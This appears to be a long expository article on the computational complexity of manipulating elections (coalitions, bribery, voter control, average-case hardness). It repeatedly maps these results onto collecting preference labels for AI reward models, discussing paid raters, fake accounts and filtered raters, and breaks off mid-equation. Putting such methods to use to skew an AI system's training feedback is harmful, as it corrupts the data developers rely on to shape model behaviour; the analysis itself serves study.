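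*Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2016) proves that unweighted manipulation is easy for a coalition whose members all vote last, under any scoring rule with a fixed limit on the number of different point values, however many candidates there are. This includes approval and veto, which use only the values 0 and 1. Under some of these rules, though, a greedy strategy of always ranking the strongest rival last can fail. In one of the paper's examples, last place costs a candidate 3 points and second-last place costs 2. The coalition wants A to win and has two ballots left, and rivals B, C and D lead A by 4, 3 and 3 points. The only plan that works is to put B second-last on both ballots, C last on one and D last on the other. Putting B last on either ballot because it has the biggest lead would fail. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's algorithm finds plans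 that work by building up a table of partial solutions.

The theorem doesn't cover the Borda count, which has as many point values as there are candidates. It also doesn't cover elections in which outsiders vote between or after the coalition's members. For those elections, the simulation settles the question only for k-approval and k-veto.

### What weights change

Many counties in New York State once used weighted voting in their governments, often giving more weight to more populous localities. In *Dichotomy for Voting Systems*, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2005) found exactly which scoring rules a coalition can easily manipulate when votes have weights and its members know all the other ballots. Manipulation is easy if every place below first earns the same number of points, and it is NP-complete under any other scoring rule, whether or not a tie counts as a win. Since sequential manipulation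 is at least as hard as the ordinary kind, those other rules are also NP-hard to manipulate in sequence.

They sum up the condition for hardness as "diversity of dislike". Under plurality, once a coalition member has put her favourite first, the rest of her ballot makes no difference. Under veto, Borda or 2-approval with three or more candidates, she also has to choose which rivals to hurt. The coalition may need to spread the damage evenly among them, which isn't always possible because a member can't divide her weight between two ballots.

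Spreading the damage is as hard as Partition, a well-known NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum. The list 8, 7, 5, 4 can be, since 8 + 4 and 7 + 5 both make 12. The list 8, 8, 5, 3 also adds up to 24, but the closest you can get is 13 and 11. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every long list of large numbers.

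To turn Partition into a veto election, suppose A has 12 vetoes, B and C have none, and the only voters left are four coalition members who want A to win. They need to give B and C at least 12 vetoes each, and their total weight is 24, so they must split it exactly in half. They can do this if their weights are 8, 7, 5 and 4, but not if they are 8, 8, 5 and 3, although 24 separate voters with one veto each could easily do it.

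Weights can therefore make manipulation hard with as few as three candidates. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor point out that without weights, a scoring rule can be hard to manipulate only if the number of candidates is unlimited. Weights can make it impractical to list every possible set of running totals. For example, forty voters with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can split between two candidates in over a trillion ways, each giving a different total. The weights have to be large to have this effect, since the Partition problem is easy when the numbers are small.

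### Two thresholds

In that veto election only the coalition has a Partition problem to solve. When outsiders have still to vote, they may have one as well. With three candidates, which side has the problem depends on what the coalition will accept:

- If it will accept only A, the outsiders all veto A, and the coalition has to divide its vetoes between B and C. The question is whether a good enough division exists, which is a question in NP.
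- If it will accept A or B, the coalition simply vetoes C, and the outsiders have to divide their vetoes between A and B. The coalition succeeds if every possible division fails, which is a question in coNP.
- If it will accept any of the three, it has already succeeded.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for the class of problems that a fast program can solve with one NP query.

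With four candidates, both sides can have a Partition problem at once. Suppose the painkiller group will accept A or B and not C or D. The group divides its vetoes between C and D while the outsiders divide theirs between A and B. The algorithm works out two thresholds:

- t₁ is the lowest ceiling the coalition can put on the scores of the candidates it won't accept.
- t₂ is the lowest ceiling the outsiders can put on the scores of the candidates the coalition would accept.

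The coalition can guarantee success exactly when t₁ ≤ t₂.

For example, suppose each of the four responses would finish with 60 points if nobody else vetoed it. The coalition's remaining weights are 8, 8, 5 and 3, so the best it can do is take 13 points from one of C and D and 11 from the other. The higher of the two then finishes with 49 points, which is t₁. The outsiders' weights are 8, 7, 5 and 4. They can take 12 points each from A and B, which makes t₂ 48, so the coalition fails by one point. If the two sides exchanged weights, t₁ would be 48 and t₂ would be 49, and the coalition would succeed.

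Finding a threshold takes a series of NP queries. The first might be whether the coalition can hold both C and D to 50 points or fewer, and each answer narrows the range. The number of queries grows with the number of digits in the weights but stays small enough for a fast program.

One query would not be enough in general, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. To prove this, Hemaspaandra and colleagues start from a harder problem about pairs of logical formulas. A choice of true or false for each variable can be read as a binary number, so every formula that has a solution has a largest one. The problem is to decide whether two formulas have the same largest solution. They do exactly when the largest number that satisfies both equals the largest that satisfies at least one. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use a translation that Klaus Wagner devised in the 1980s to encode the "both" condition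 in the coalition's weights and the "at least one" condition in the outsiders' weights, so that a larger solution gives a more even division of vetoes. Comparing the two thresholds then shows whether the formulas have the same largest solution.

The outsiders make weighted veto harder to manipulate than it would be if the coalition voted last. The coalition can still settle all its ballots in advance, so the added difficulty does not come from the two sides having to react to each other. The difficulty therefore stops at P with NP queries however many members the coalition has, whereas under the artificial rules it rises with each additional member.

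### When a tie is not good enough

*Ties Matter* explains that counting a tie as a win amounts to breaking ties in favour of the manipulator's candidate, which the greedy method of Bartholdi and colleagues assumed. In sequential plurality elections with weighted votes, this assumption determines whether manipulation is computationally easy or hard, even with only two candidates.

Suppose that A and B have no votes yet, and that the painkiller group would be happy with either as long as one wins outright. The group's last remaining voter has weight zero, so only the four outsiders who vote after her can affect the result. If their weights are 8, 7, 5 and 4, they can split 12–12 and force a tie. If their weights are 8, 8, 5 and 3, they can't tie, so A or B will win outright. In general, the group can guarantee an outright winner exactly when the outsiders' weights can't be divided into two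 sets with equal totals, so deciding whether it can do so is coNP-hard.

For the destructive version, the same weights go to four coalition members, who vote last. They can prevent any outright winner exactly when their weights can be divided equally, so deciding whether they can is NP-hard.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues extend the proof to more candidates by ensuring that no additional candidate can tie. For three candidates, they double the voters' weights to 16, 14, 10 and 8, and give the additional candidate 23 votes at the start. Its total is then always odd and the other two totals are always even, so the only possible tie for first place is between the original two candidates, at 24 votes each.

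They call this perhaps the most dramatic contrast yet between counting ties as wins and requiring an outright winner. The main earlier example held only for some versions of Copeland's rule with exactly three candidates.

Requiring an outright win doesn't make plurality hard for every coalition, though. If the painkiller group will accept only A, it still votes for A every time, the outsiders still vote for A's strongest rival, and the test changes only in that A must finish strictly ahead. The problem becomes hard when the coalition would accept either of two candidates but not a tie between them. Even then, it is easy if a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, breaks every tie. There is then always a single winner, so the coalition can use the original plurality test and count the alphabetically earlier of two tied candidates as ahead.

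### The pattern, and the rules outside it

Plurality, k-approval and k-veto are all easy to manipulate in sequence when every vote has equal weight and a tie counts as a win. The hardness results in the table all depend on weighted votes, and those for plurality also depend on requiring an outright winner.

Other rules are hard to manipulate even when votes are unweighted, but they are already hard when the coalition votes last. Besides second-order Copeland and instant runoff, *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) lists ranked pairs as NP-hard for a single manipulator. It lists maximin, which scores each candidate by its worst head-to-head result, as NP-hard for two. All of these rules remain at least NP-hard to manipulate when votes are cast in sequence.

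A voting rule that is easy to manipulate when all the other ballots are known is not necessarily easy to manipulate in sequence. For example, *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) proves that a coalition that knows all the other ballots can quickly work out how to manipulate Schulze's rule, which is based on chains of head-to-head victories. This is true even with weighted votes, if ties count as wins. But a fast method for a coalition that votes last may not help one that has to prepare for outsiders' later ballots.

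For unweighted Borda, none of these results narrows the gap between the NP-hardness that Davies and colleagues proved and the general limit of PSPACE.

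## Is it harder to bribe voters or to choose who votes?

The sixty-first rater's allies agreed to help before the vote began. The painkiller maker could instead start with no allies and pay raters as they log in. Someone on the developer's side who wants A to win could also decide whose comparisons count. Voting theorists call paying voters bribery and choosing whose votes count control, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues have studied a sequential version of each.

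### Paying voters as they arrive

*The Complexity of Online Bribery in Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2019) gives the example of a department chair who meets the faculty one by one on the morning of a vote. At each meeting, the chair learns how the person plans to vote and how much it would cost to change that vote, then decides whether to offer them a pay rise from a limited fund.

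In this model, the briber knows from the start the voting order, each voter's price and, if votes are weighted, each voter's weight. The briber learns a voter's planned ballot only when that voter's turn comes, and must decide then whether to bribe them. A bribed voter casts whatever ballot the briber chooses. A budget limits total spending or, if voters have no prices, the number of voters bribed. Like the coalition, the briber wants a guaranteed result.

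Suppose the raters vote by plurality. So far A has 10 votes, B has 12 and C has 7, and six raters are left. The one who has just logged in plans to vote for B and would switch for $3. The other five would charge $1, $2, $2, $4 and $5. The maker has $8 and will accept only A as the winner.

| Decision now | Later raters the maker can buy | A's final total | B's final total, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
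| Pay the current rater $3 | Those charging $1, $2 and $2 | 14 | 14 |
| Don't pay her | Those charging $1, $2 and $2 | 13 | 15 |

The maker has to pay her because A needs four of the six votes, and the only four raters the maker can afford include her. If she had already planned to name A, the maker could have saved the $3 for her vote and bought three of the others for $5.

As in plurality manipulation, each side's best votes are obvious, so the briber only has to choose whom to buy. If all votes count equally, the briber buys the cheapest voters, and if all voters cost the same, the briber buys those with the most weight. In the journal version of the paper, Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that both cases are in P, but that the problem is NP-complete when voters differ in both price and weight, even with two candidates.

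Suppose A and B have no votes yet and the last four voters have weights 8, 7, 5 and 4. Each charges a dollar per unit of weight, the first plans to vote for B, and the briber has $12. To guarantee A a tie, the briber must buy voters whose weights add up to exactly 12, which is the Partition problem again. Buying the voters with weights 8 and 4 works. If the weights were 8, 8, 5 and 3, the briber could buy a total weight of at most 11 with $12, and A could lose by 11 to 13.

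Here too, the problem is hard only when the numbers are large. A briber can make a table showing the most weight each sum of money can buy. With 200 raters, prices in whole cents and a budget of $1,000, the table has 20 million entries, which an ordinary computer can fill in quickly.

### When a later vote is worth more

Under plurality, two voters with the same weight and price who have yet to vote are equally useful to the briber, but under other rules the later one may be more useful. In the ten-rater Borda election, the painkiller group could guarantee A at least a tie by controlling the eighth and tenth ballots, but not by controlling the eighth and ninth. If the eighth and ninth raters charge $1 each and the tenth charges $3, a briber with $4 has to buy the eighth ballot and save the other $3 for the tenth instead of buying the ninth.

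A program can still find the cheapest successful set of bribes quickly if votes count equally and the number of candidates is fixed. For each possible running total of the candidates' points, it records the least money needed to secure the result from there. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use this method to show that, in this setting, priced bribery is in P under every scoring rule, including a Borda count over four headache responses.

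If voters also cost the same, the best plan is to wait and bribe the last ones. But with an unlimited number of candidates, deciding how those voters should vote can still be hard. In a Borda election, a briber who buys the last two votes faces the same problem as a coalition of two voting together at the end, which is NP-hard.

Bribery can be harder or easier when voters vote in sequence. In three-candidate veto elections with weighted votes and no prices, ordinary bribery is NP-complete, while sequential bribery is complete for P with one NP query, as coalition manipulation is. Under approval voting, where each voter may approve any number of candidates, ordinary bribery is NP-complete even with unweighted votes and no prices, but sequential bribery is in P.

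An ordinary briber under approval voting sees every ballot and has to choose which to replace, and each replacement takes approvals away from a different combination of rivals. A sequential briber can't change ballots already cast and doesn't know the later ones, so the worst case is simply that every unbribed voter approves all the candidates the briber wants to stop. The sequential problem is easier to compute because the briber has less information and fewer options, so this isn't evidence that sequential elections are easier to buy.

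### Deciding whose vote counts

In the control model, an organiser sees each ballot as it arrives and decides at once whether to discard it, with a limit on how many can be discarded. Hemaspaandra and colleagues imagine a dean who collects paper ballots around a table and can slip a few into her pocket without anyone noticing. In another version, some voters count automatically and the organiser may add a limited number of others. The organiser can't alter a ballot in either version.

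Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections*, show that adding and deleting voters are both computationally easy under plurality. Suppose A has 45 votes, B has 42 and ten voters are left. If all ten choose B, the organiser must discard seven of their ballots to give A a tie. A briber could make A win with only four bribes, because each would take a vote from B and give it to A. Being able to add voters later would not guarantee A even a tie, since the available voters may include no supporters of A.

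That shows that requiring guarantees suits this attack poorly. Hemaspaandra and colleagues acknowledge that an organiser who can't alter ballots may be powerless if every later voter is hostile. They say they wanted to find out how hard control can get, and they hope others will study less pessimistic models.

One form of control is hard even under plurality. The organiser assigns each voter, on arrival, to one of two groups. Each group votes, and the winning candidates go on to a final in which everybody votes. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether the organiser can guarantee success is coNP-hard. In their construction, the voters still to come can put minor candidates into the final, who then take votes from the organiser's favourite. With many candidates, there are too many possible finals to check one by one.

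Neveling (2021), in *A Computational Complexity Study of Various Types of Electoral Control*, reports joint work with Rothe showing that all three kinds of voter control are coNP-hard under the Borda count. The proof for deletion uses an organiser who has no deletions left, so the only question is whether the remaining voters could make an unwanted candidate the sole winner. This is the ordinary problem of a coalition voting at the end. The theorem therefore shows that it can be hard to tell whether a result is already safe, but not that it is hard to choose which ballots to discard.

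An organiser can also add or remove candidates as they come up. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2012), in *The Complexity of Controlling Candidate-Sequential Elections*, found that this can be PSPACE-complete in general but is easy under plurality, and Neveling found it easy under Borda too. If the organiser can't keep out some unwelcome later candidate, every voter might rank that candidate first, so the organiser can't guarantee the result they want.

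### Which attack is harder in general?

Bribery and control, like coalition manipulation, can be PSPACE-complete under artificial rules whose votes are easy to count, if the number of bribes, additions or deletions can grow with the election. Bribery and control differ in difficulty when that number has a fixed limit k. The middle column of the table shows the hardest each problem can get under any rule with an easy count, and some artificial rules reach that maximum.

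| Attack | At most k coalition members, bribes, additions or deletions | Plurality with equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition manipulation | Level 2k, beginning with "there exists" | In P |
| Bribery | Level 2k + 1, beginning with "for all" | In P, even with prices |
| Adding or deleting voters | coNP | In P |

Control is the easiest of the three here because deleting a voter is a yes-or-no choice. With 140 raters left and at most two deletions, there are only 9,871 possible sets of deletions. If the organiser can't guarantee success, a list of how hostile raters would vote in response to each set proves it. For any fixed limit on deletions, this list is short enough to check quickly, so the problem is in coNP. A briber also has to choose the new ballot, and with many candidates there are too many possible ballots for a similar list.

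The number of "there exists" and "for all" blocks in the bribery problem depends on how many bribes are available, not on how many voters remain, even though the briber could pay any of them. With one bribe, the question is whether, for all the ballots the voters might plan to cast, there exists a moment, recognisable from the ballots seen so far, when the briber can buy a ballot that secures the result for all the ballots that might follow. (The briber may not need a bribe at all.) That makes three blocks, and each further bribe adds two. The first "for all" is there because a briber can watch voters pass before acting, while a coalition member whose turn has come must vote.

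To prove that some rules reach this limit, Hemaspaandra and colleagues again use a candidate whose name is a formula. In the coalition proof, they decide which voters belong to the coalition and so which variables it controls. A briber, however, chooses which voters to buy, and might buy one who was meant to be an opponent. To prevent this, they add a variable for each voter the briber is supposed to buy, and the formula can be true only if all of these variables are. Any of those voters left unbribed could make the formula false, so the briber has to buy them all, which uses up the whole budget.

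Bribery with prices is at least as hard as coalition manipulation under every voting rule, because any coalition problem can be turned into a bribery problem. In the bribery version, the coalition's members charge nothing, everyone else charges $1, and the briber has a budget of zero, so the briber can control only the coalition's ballots.

### Paid labels, extra accounts and filtered raters

None of these papers is about preference labels, so any comparison with feedback collection is only an analogy. The closest equivalent to bribery is paying raters to give particular labels. But the model also covers bribers limited by something other than money, such as the time it takes to persuade people or the risk of being caught altering a vote in transit. A contractor who passes labels on to a developer and changes only a few, for fear of being caught, would therefore also count as a briber.

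In the model, the briber knows what each rater would charge and what each would report without payment. A real briber may not know either. If a real briber offers every rater the same sum and the system counts all raters equally, the situation is closer to the simplest version of the model, where the best plan is to wait for the last raters. That plan requires knowing when feedback collection will end.

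An attacker who opens fake accounts decides what each one reports, so the accounts are more like members of a coalition whose size the attacker chooses. Under plurality, each fake account adds one vote for A, while bribing a rater who would have chosen B also takes a vote away from B, so it takes two fake accounts to match one bribe. In the control model of adding voters, the organiser can't dictate what an added voter reports. That model better fits an operator who keeps a pool of reserve raters and looks at their labels before deciding whether to include them.

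Deleting voters corresponds to an operator's filtering out raters during collection. Hemaspaandra and colleagues mention a doctored voting machine that can suppress only so many ballots before it seriously risks detection, and a filter that removes a few inconvenient raters would be similar. A developer exercises control in this sense by checking the running totals before deciding whom to drop, but not by dropping everyone who fails a test fixed in advance.

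An operator who stores the labels can also wait until all of them are in before choosing which to discard. This is the ordinary control problem with full information. It is easy under plurality, but Neveling lists it as NP-hard under Borda when the aim is to make a particular candidate win.

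## Does hardness in the worst case stop manipulation in practice?

If a voting rule is NP-hard to manipulate, then on standard assumptions every fast method of finding a manipulation fails in at least one election, but it may not fail often. The 1989 proof relies on elections with carefully arranged ties, which may rarely occur in real elections. Procaccia and colleagues point out that even when a rule is NP-hard to manipulate, manipulation could be easy in almost every election that arises in practice.

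Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, give Partition as an example of an NP-complete problem that is easy in a large majority of practical settings. Suppose a coalition has twenty weights between 1 and 100 to divide between two rivals. There are over a million ways to divide them, but the weights add up to 2,000 at most, so there are usually many even splits if the sum is even. If a nearly even split is enough, a program can get as close as the coalition needs, though closer splits take longer to find.

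### Two manipulators in a Borda election

*Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014) gives a full proof that manipulating the Borda count is NP-hard for two voters who vote last.

Suppose there are five responses and the last two voters belong to the painkiller group. Both put A first, so each of their ballots gives the four rivals 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in some order. Each rival has a limit on how many points it can gain without overtaking A. If the limits for B, C, D and E are 0, 2, 4 and 6, both members can vote A, E, D, C, B, and A ties for first. If the limits are 0, 1, 5 and 6, the group fails, although the total is still 12. The two ballots give the rivals exactly 12 points, so each rival would have to reach its limit exactly. E must then come second on both ballots and B last on both, which gives C at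 least 2 points when its limit is 1.

The general problem is to decide whether two orderings of the same whole numbers can add up to a given list of sums. Unlike Partition, it is NP-complete even when the numbers are small.

A simple method called Reverse makes this hardness matter less than it seems to. Each coalition member in turn puts A first and ranks the rivals from the weakest so far to the strongest. Conitzer and Walsh report a proof that Reverse never needs more than one member beyond the minimum. If seven members are the fewest who could make A win, six can't do it by any method and eight can always do it with Reverse, so the problem is hard only for a coalition of exactly seven.

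Reverse needs the additional member in the following case. Two raters have ranked the headache responses D, B, C, A and C, D, B, A, so A has 0 points, B has 3, C has 4 and D has 5. Reverse's first ballot, A, B, C, D, brings A to 3 points and each rival to 5. Its second brings A to 6, but one rival reaches 7. A third ballot is needed to put A ahead, by 9 points to 7.

Davies and colleagues devised a better method, Average Fit, which plans all the ballots together. Two ballots with A on top would give A 6 points, so B has room for 3 more, C for 2 and D for 1. The scores left for the rivals are 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and each rival must receive two of them. At each step, Average Fit divides each rival's remaining room by the number of scores it still has to receive, then gives the rival with the highest average the largest remaining score that fits. If averages tie, the rival with fewer scores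 so far goes first.

| Score given | Room left for B | Room left for C | Room left for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 to B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 to C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to C and 0 to D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ballots A, B, D, C and A, C, B, D give these scores, and all four responses finish on 6 points, so two members are enough. Average Fit doesn't record which ballot each score belongs to, but Davies and colleagues prove that the scores can always be sorted into valid ballots.

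They tested these methods, along with a third called Largest Fit, which gives the largest remaining score to the rival with the most room. Their elections had 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 voters outside the coalition. One set of elections used random, independent rankings, and the other used correlated votes, with about a 50% chance that the second voter copied the first. The table shows how often each method found a manipulation using the smallest possible coalition.

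| Method | Independent votes (32,502 elections) | Correlated votes (31,529 elections) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Largest Fit | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Average Fit | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Election size made little difference to Average Fit. With 128 candidates and independent votes, it found the minimum 98% of the time and needed 9.31 members on average, compared with a true average minimum of 9.29.

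Davies and colleagues checked the answers with a general-purpose solver that searches for the exact minimum, and gave it an hour for each election. They left out the elections it failed to finish, which may have been among the hardest. There were only 178 of these across both sets, so even an exact search was nearly always feasible.

### Where the hard elections are

Toby Walsh, who worked on the Borda experiments, ran similar tests on veto with weighted votes and on instant runoff. Conitzer and Walsh's summary of the results reports that, under veto, his program could easily find a manipulation or prove that none existed, except in rather artificial elections that were "hung", or very finely balanced. The earlier veto election, in which the coalition had to split its weight exactly in half, was hung in this sense. If the coalition had some weight to spare, an uneven split would be enough.

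For instant runoff, Walsh used an algorithm that finds every candidate a single manipulator could make win. Its worst-case running time grows in proportion to 1.62ᵐ, where m is the number of candidates. This factor is about 15,500 for 20 candidates and nearly 10²¹ for 100. Walsh found that the algorithm was often quick even with hundreds of candidates, so the test elections were usually far from the worst case.

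In a large election, a coalition's size is often enough to tell whether it can succeed. Conitzer and Walsh describe a theorem that covers a very wide class of voting rules, under some assumptions about how votes are distributed. As the number of voters grows, a coalition's chance of being able to manipulate the result falls towards zero if its size grows more slowly than the square root of that number, and rises towards one if it grows faster. The square root matters because, when votes are random and independent, the gap between the leading candidates tends to be about that size. For 200 raters the square root is about 14, and for 20,000 it is about 141. The theorem describes what happens as elections grow, so it doesn't settle whether 20 members out of 200 are enough. But it suggests that close calls, where a hard calculation might be needed, occur mostly when the coalition's size is near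 the square root.

### Could another rule be hard most of the time?

Researchers have tried to design rules that are usually hard to manipulate. In a 2006 paper, Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, explained why these attempts had failed. Their algorithm works with any rule, for a coalition that votes last and knows all the other ballots:

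1. Choose any ballots for the coalition and see who wins. Call the winner A.
2. For each other candidate in turn, have every member put that candidate first and A last. Stop if the winner is no longer A.

With 20 candidates, the method counts the votes at most 20 times. It finds every candidate the coalition can make win if the election meets two conditions. First, there must be exactly two such candidates. Second, for any two candidates A and B, if the coalition can make B win, then A must not win when every member ranks B first and A last.

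Conitzer and Sandholm argue that most manipulable elections have both properties. Ranking a candidate higher should normally help it, and the candidates' scores tend to spread out as the number of voters grows. A coalition may occasionally be able to choose between the top two, but a close contest among three is much rarer. For example, if ranking a candidate higher never hurts it in 95% of manipulable elections, and the coalition can choose between exactly two winners in 90%, then at least 85% have both properties, and the algorithm succeeds in all of those. In their experiments, a large fraction of the manipulable elections under common rules had both properties.

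The argument doesn't cover every voting rule. Conitzer and Sandholm mention one that counts a ballot only if part of it encodes the solution to a hard factoring problem. This rule would always be hard to manipulate, but voting honestly would be just as hard. The algorithm can also fail when the manipulators could make any of three candidates win, and some of the hard instances with weighted votes are of this kind.

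### How often does a random lie work?

Researchers have also studied how often a single voter could gain by misreporting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that this happens in some election. Three papers show that such elections can't be vanishingly rare under any reasonable rule, if every ranking is equally likely and voters choose independently. If they were vanishingly rare, nobody would need computational hardness for protection.

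*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) considers a random voter who replaces her ballot with a random one. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) covers four or more options and considers a random voter who shuffles four neighbouring options on her ballot. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) uses the same kind of shuffle but drops the condition that the voting rule treats all options alike.

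The table gives the lowest possible chance that the voter gets a result she prefers, with n voters, m options, and constants C and C′. The number ε measures how far the rule is from being immune to manipulation. Roughly, it is the fraction of elections whose winner would have to change to make the rule dictatorial or leave only two possible winners.

| Theorem | Options | Must the rule treat options alike? | Chance of success is at least |
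|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | Yes | C′ε² / n |
| Friedgut and colleagues | 3 | No | Cε⁶ / n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | Yes | ε² / (10⁹ n⁴ m³⁴) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | No | ε¹⁵ / (10⁴¹ n⁶⁸ m¹⁶⁷) |

The chance that a random election is manipulable at all has similar lower bounds. It is at least ε² / (10⁴ n³ m³⁰) in Isaksson and colleagues' theorem and at least ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶) in Mossel and Rácz's.

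The results for three options don't bear directly on computational hardness, since a voter can try all six ballots. With many options she can't try them all, but these theorems suggest that she may not need to. The chance of success shrinks only as a fixed power of the number of voters and options, so repeated guessing is fast by the standards of complexity theory. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

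Requiring a rule to treat all options alike can conflict with treating all voters alike. Suppose 200 raters split evenly among the ballots ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. The four responses are then in identical positions, so any rule that picks a single winner has to favour either a response or a rater. Mossel and Rácz's theorem covers rules that break such ties in favour of a response.

We can infer little about real elections from these numbers. With 200 raters and four responses, the minimum chance of manipulation guaranteed by Isaksson and colleagues is smaller than one in 10³⁸, and the one from Mossel and Rácz is smaller than one in 10²⁹⁸. Mossel and Rácz say their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to optimise them. The true chance could be much higher, but under at least some rules it has to fall as the number of voters grows. For example, Friedgut and colleagues note that under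 plurality with n voters, the share of elections that any given voter can manipulate is at most on the order of 1/√n.

They also explain why the theorems don't rule out computational protection. Real votes are far from uniformly random, and for any rule there are patterns of voting that leave no opportunity to manipulate. Even where opportunities are common, most voters might have no useful lie to tell or no efficient way to find one.

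### Rules that resist better, and people without computers

Some rules are harder to manipulate than Borda. Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, and Nanson's eliminates every candidate below the average score in each round. Davies and colleagues prove that manipulating either rule is NP-hard, even for one manipulator. In their tests on small elections with five candidates, five voters outside the coalition and independent random votes, Average Fit found the smallest successful coalition in 75.8% of elections under Baldwin's rule and 78.0% under Nanson's, compared with 99.8% under Borda. Reverse also loses the guarantee it has under Borda. In one election with seven candidates and 84 voters under Baldwin's rule, it uses at least 20 more coalition members than necessary.

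However, this resistance is only to rules of thumb. Five candidates can be ranked in only 120 ways. Davies and colleagues found the true minimum in these elections by brute force, and a manipulator could do the same.

Hardness may be a better deterrent for someone without a computer. Planning ballots for a coalition with dozens of options would be tedious by hand, even with Average Fit. But a lone voter under Borda hardly needs a method, because ranking the strongest rival last is an obvious trick. Faliszewski and Procaccia illustrate this with an invented election between B, L and U. Of 209 voters, 104 prefer L to B to U, 98 prefer B to L to U, and 7 prefer U to B to L. If everyone is honest, B beats L by 307 points to 306, while U has 14. If one supporter of L ranks B last, B and L tie. But it is hard for a voter to predict how many others will also lie. If every supporter of L ranks B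 last and every supporter of B ranks L last, U wins with 216 points, although 202 of the 209 voters like it least.

Faliszewski and Procaccia expected software to be a greater threat than people, because it has the computing power to analyse an election at length and no moral obligation to be honest.

### Language models and quantum computers

A rater could ask a language model how to vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing how well such models manipulate. It has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates, and covers five voting rules. The model plays one voter, sees the other four ballots and submits its own. It can gain by misreporting its preferences in exactly half of the elections. The paper reports scores for some simple strategies but none for language models.

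In the manipulable elections, a random ballot gets the voter a better result 22% of the time. The rate is 12.8% under Borda and 29.9% under instant runoff, even though, of the two, only instant runoff is NP-hard for a single manipulator. With so few candidates, worst-case hardness doesn't indicate which rule is easier to exploit by luck. With limited information, however, instant runoff has been comparatively hard for neural networks to learn to manipulate. Random ballots also often give the voter a worse result, so on average they improve the winner by only 0.05 places in the voter's true ranking, compared with 1.26 for the best possible ballot.

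Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues produce their answer key with a short program that tries every ballot, of which there are never more than 120. A language model that can write and run code could do the same instead of guessing or reasoning its way through the ballots.

Schierreich raises the possibility that quantum computers could weaken the protection for larger elections. Grover's algorithm, a quantum method, can search n possibilities in about √n steps, where an ordinary search needs about n. With 20 options, there are about 2.4 billion billion possible ballots, which it could search in about 1.6 billion steps. But the number of steps would still grow exponentially, and with 33 options the quantum search would take more steps than an ordinary search takes with 20.

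For a single manipulator under instant runoff, the ordinary algorithm that Walsh tested already does far better. Its worst-case growth factor for 20 candidates is about 15,500, because it uses the structure of the rule to narrow the search. In 2024, Schierreich described quantum algorithms for manipulating elections as unexplored and saw no evidence that a practical quantum computer was near.

### When outsiders have still to vote

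The experiments on Borda, veto and instant runoff all assume that the manipulators know every other ballot. They apply directly to a coalition that can vote last, but the sixty-first rater has to vote before she sees the remaining ballots. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved only worst-case results for her problem and called for studies of typical cases.

Conitzer and Walsh describe simulations of a related problem, in which all voters are strategic, know each other's preferences and vote one at a time. With random preferences, the winners weren't as bad as worst-case examples had suggested. But the simulations measured how good the results were, not how hard it was for a coalition to guarantee a particular result.

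The painkiller group can easily work out, without a search, whether it can guarantee a win for A. Suppose all nineteen of the sixty-first rater's allies are still to come, along with 120 outsiders. If every outsider ranks B first and A last, B gains 360 points on A. The group can win back at most 60 of these with its twenty ballots, so A would need to be 300 points ahead already. The first sixty raters can't have given A a lead of more than 180, so the group can't guarantee that A will win, whatever they reported.

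The same reasoning applies whenever hostile outsiders could easily outvote the coalition. It can be hard to tell whether the coalition can guarantee its result only if the contest would stay close even when the outsiders voted against it as effectively as possible. This will rarely be true for a small group in a long queue of voters.

The sixty-first rater is more likely to want the ballot that gives A the best chance. She could assume that later outsiders will vote much like earlier ones and that her allies will follow a simple method such as Reverse. A computer could then simulate the rest of the vote a few thousand times for each of her 24 possible ballots and pick the ballot that makes A win most often. This might not find the best plan for the whole group, and it would mislead her if later raters voted very differently from what she assumed. But it would be quick, and the theorems about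 guarantees don't rule out its working well.

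## What voting rule does training on preference labels apply?

The totals on the raters' screen are Borda counts, but a developer who trains a reward model fits Bradley–Terry scores instead of adding up wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the two methods rank responses the same way in an idealised setting. This matters because we could learn little about training from theorems about Borda if the rankings differed.

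### Why the scores follow the wins

Suppose raters have compared several responses to one prompt, and the developer is free to give each response any score. Write W_A for the number of comparisons A won, n_AB for the number between A and B, and σ(r_A − r_B) for the Bradley–Terry chance that A beats B, where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Raising A's score makes the labels that A won more probable and the labels it lost less probable. At the best-fitting scores these two effects cancel out, which happens when

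W_A = n_AB σ(r_A − r_B) + n_AC σ(r_A − r_C) + …

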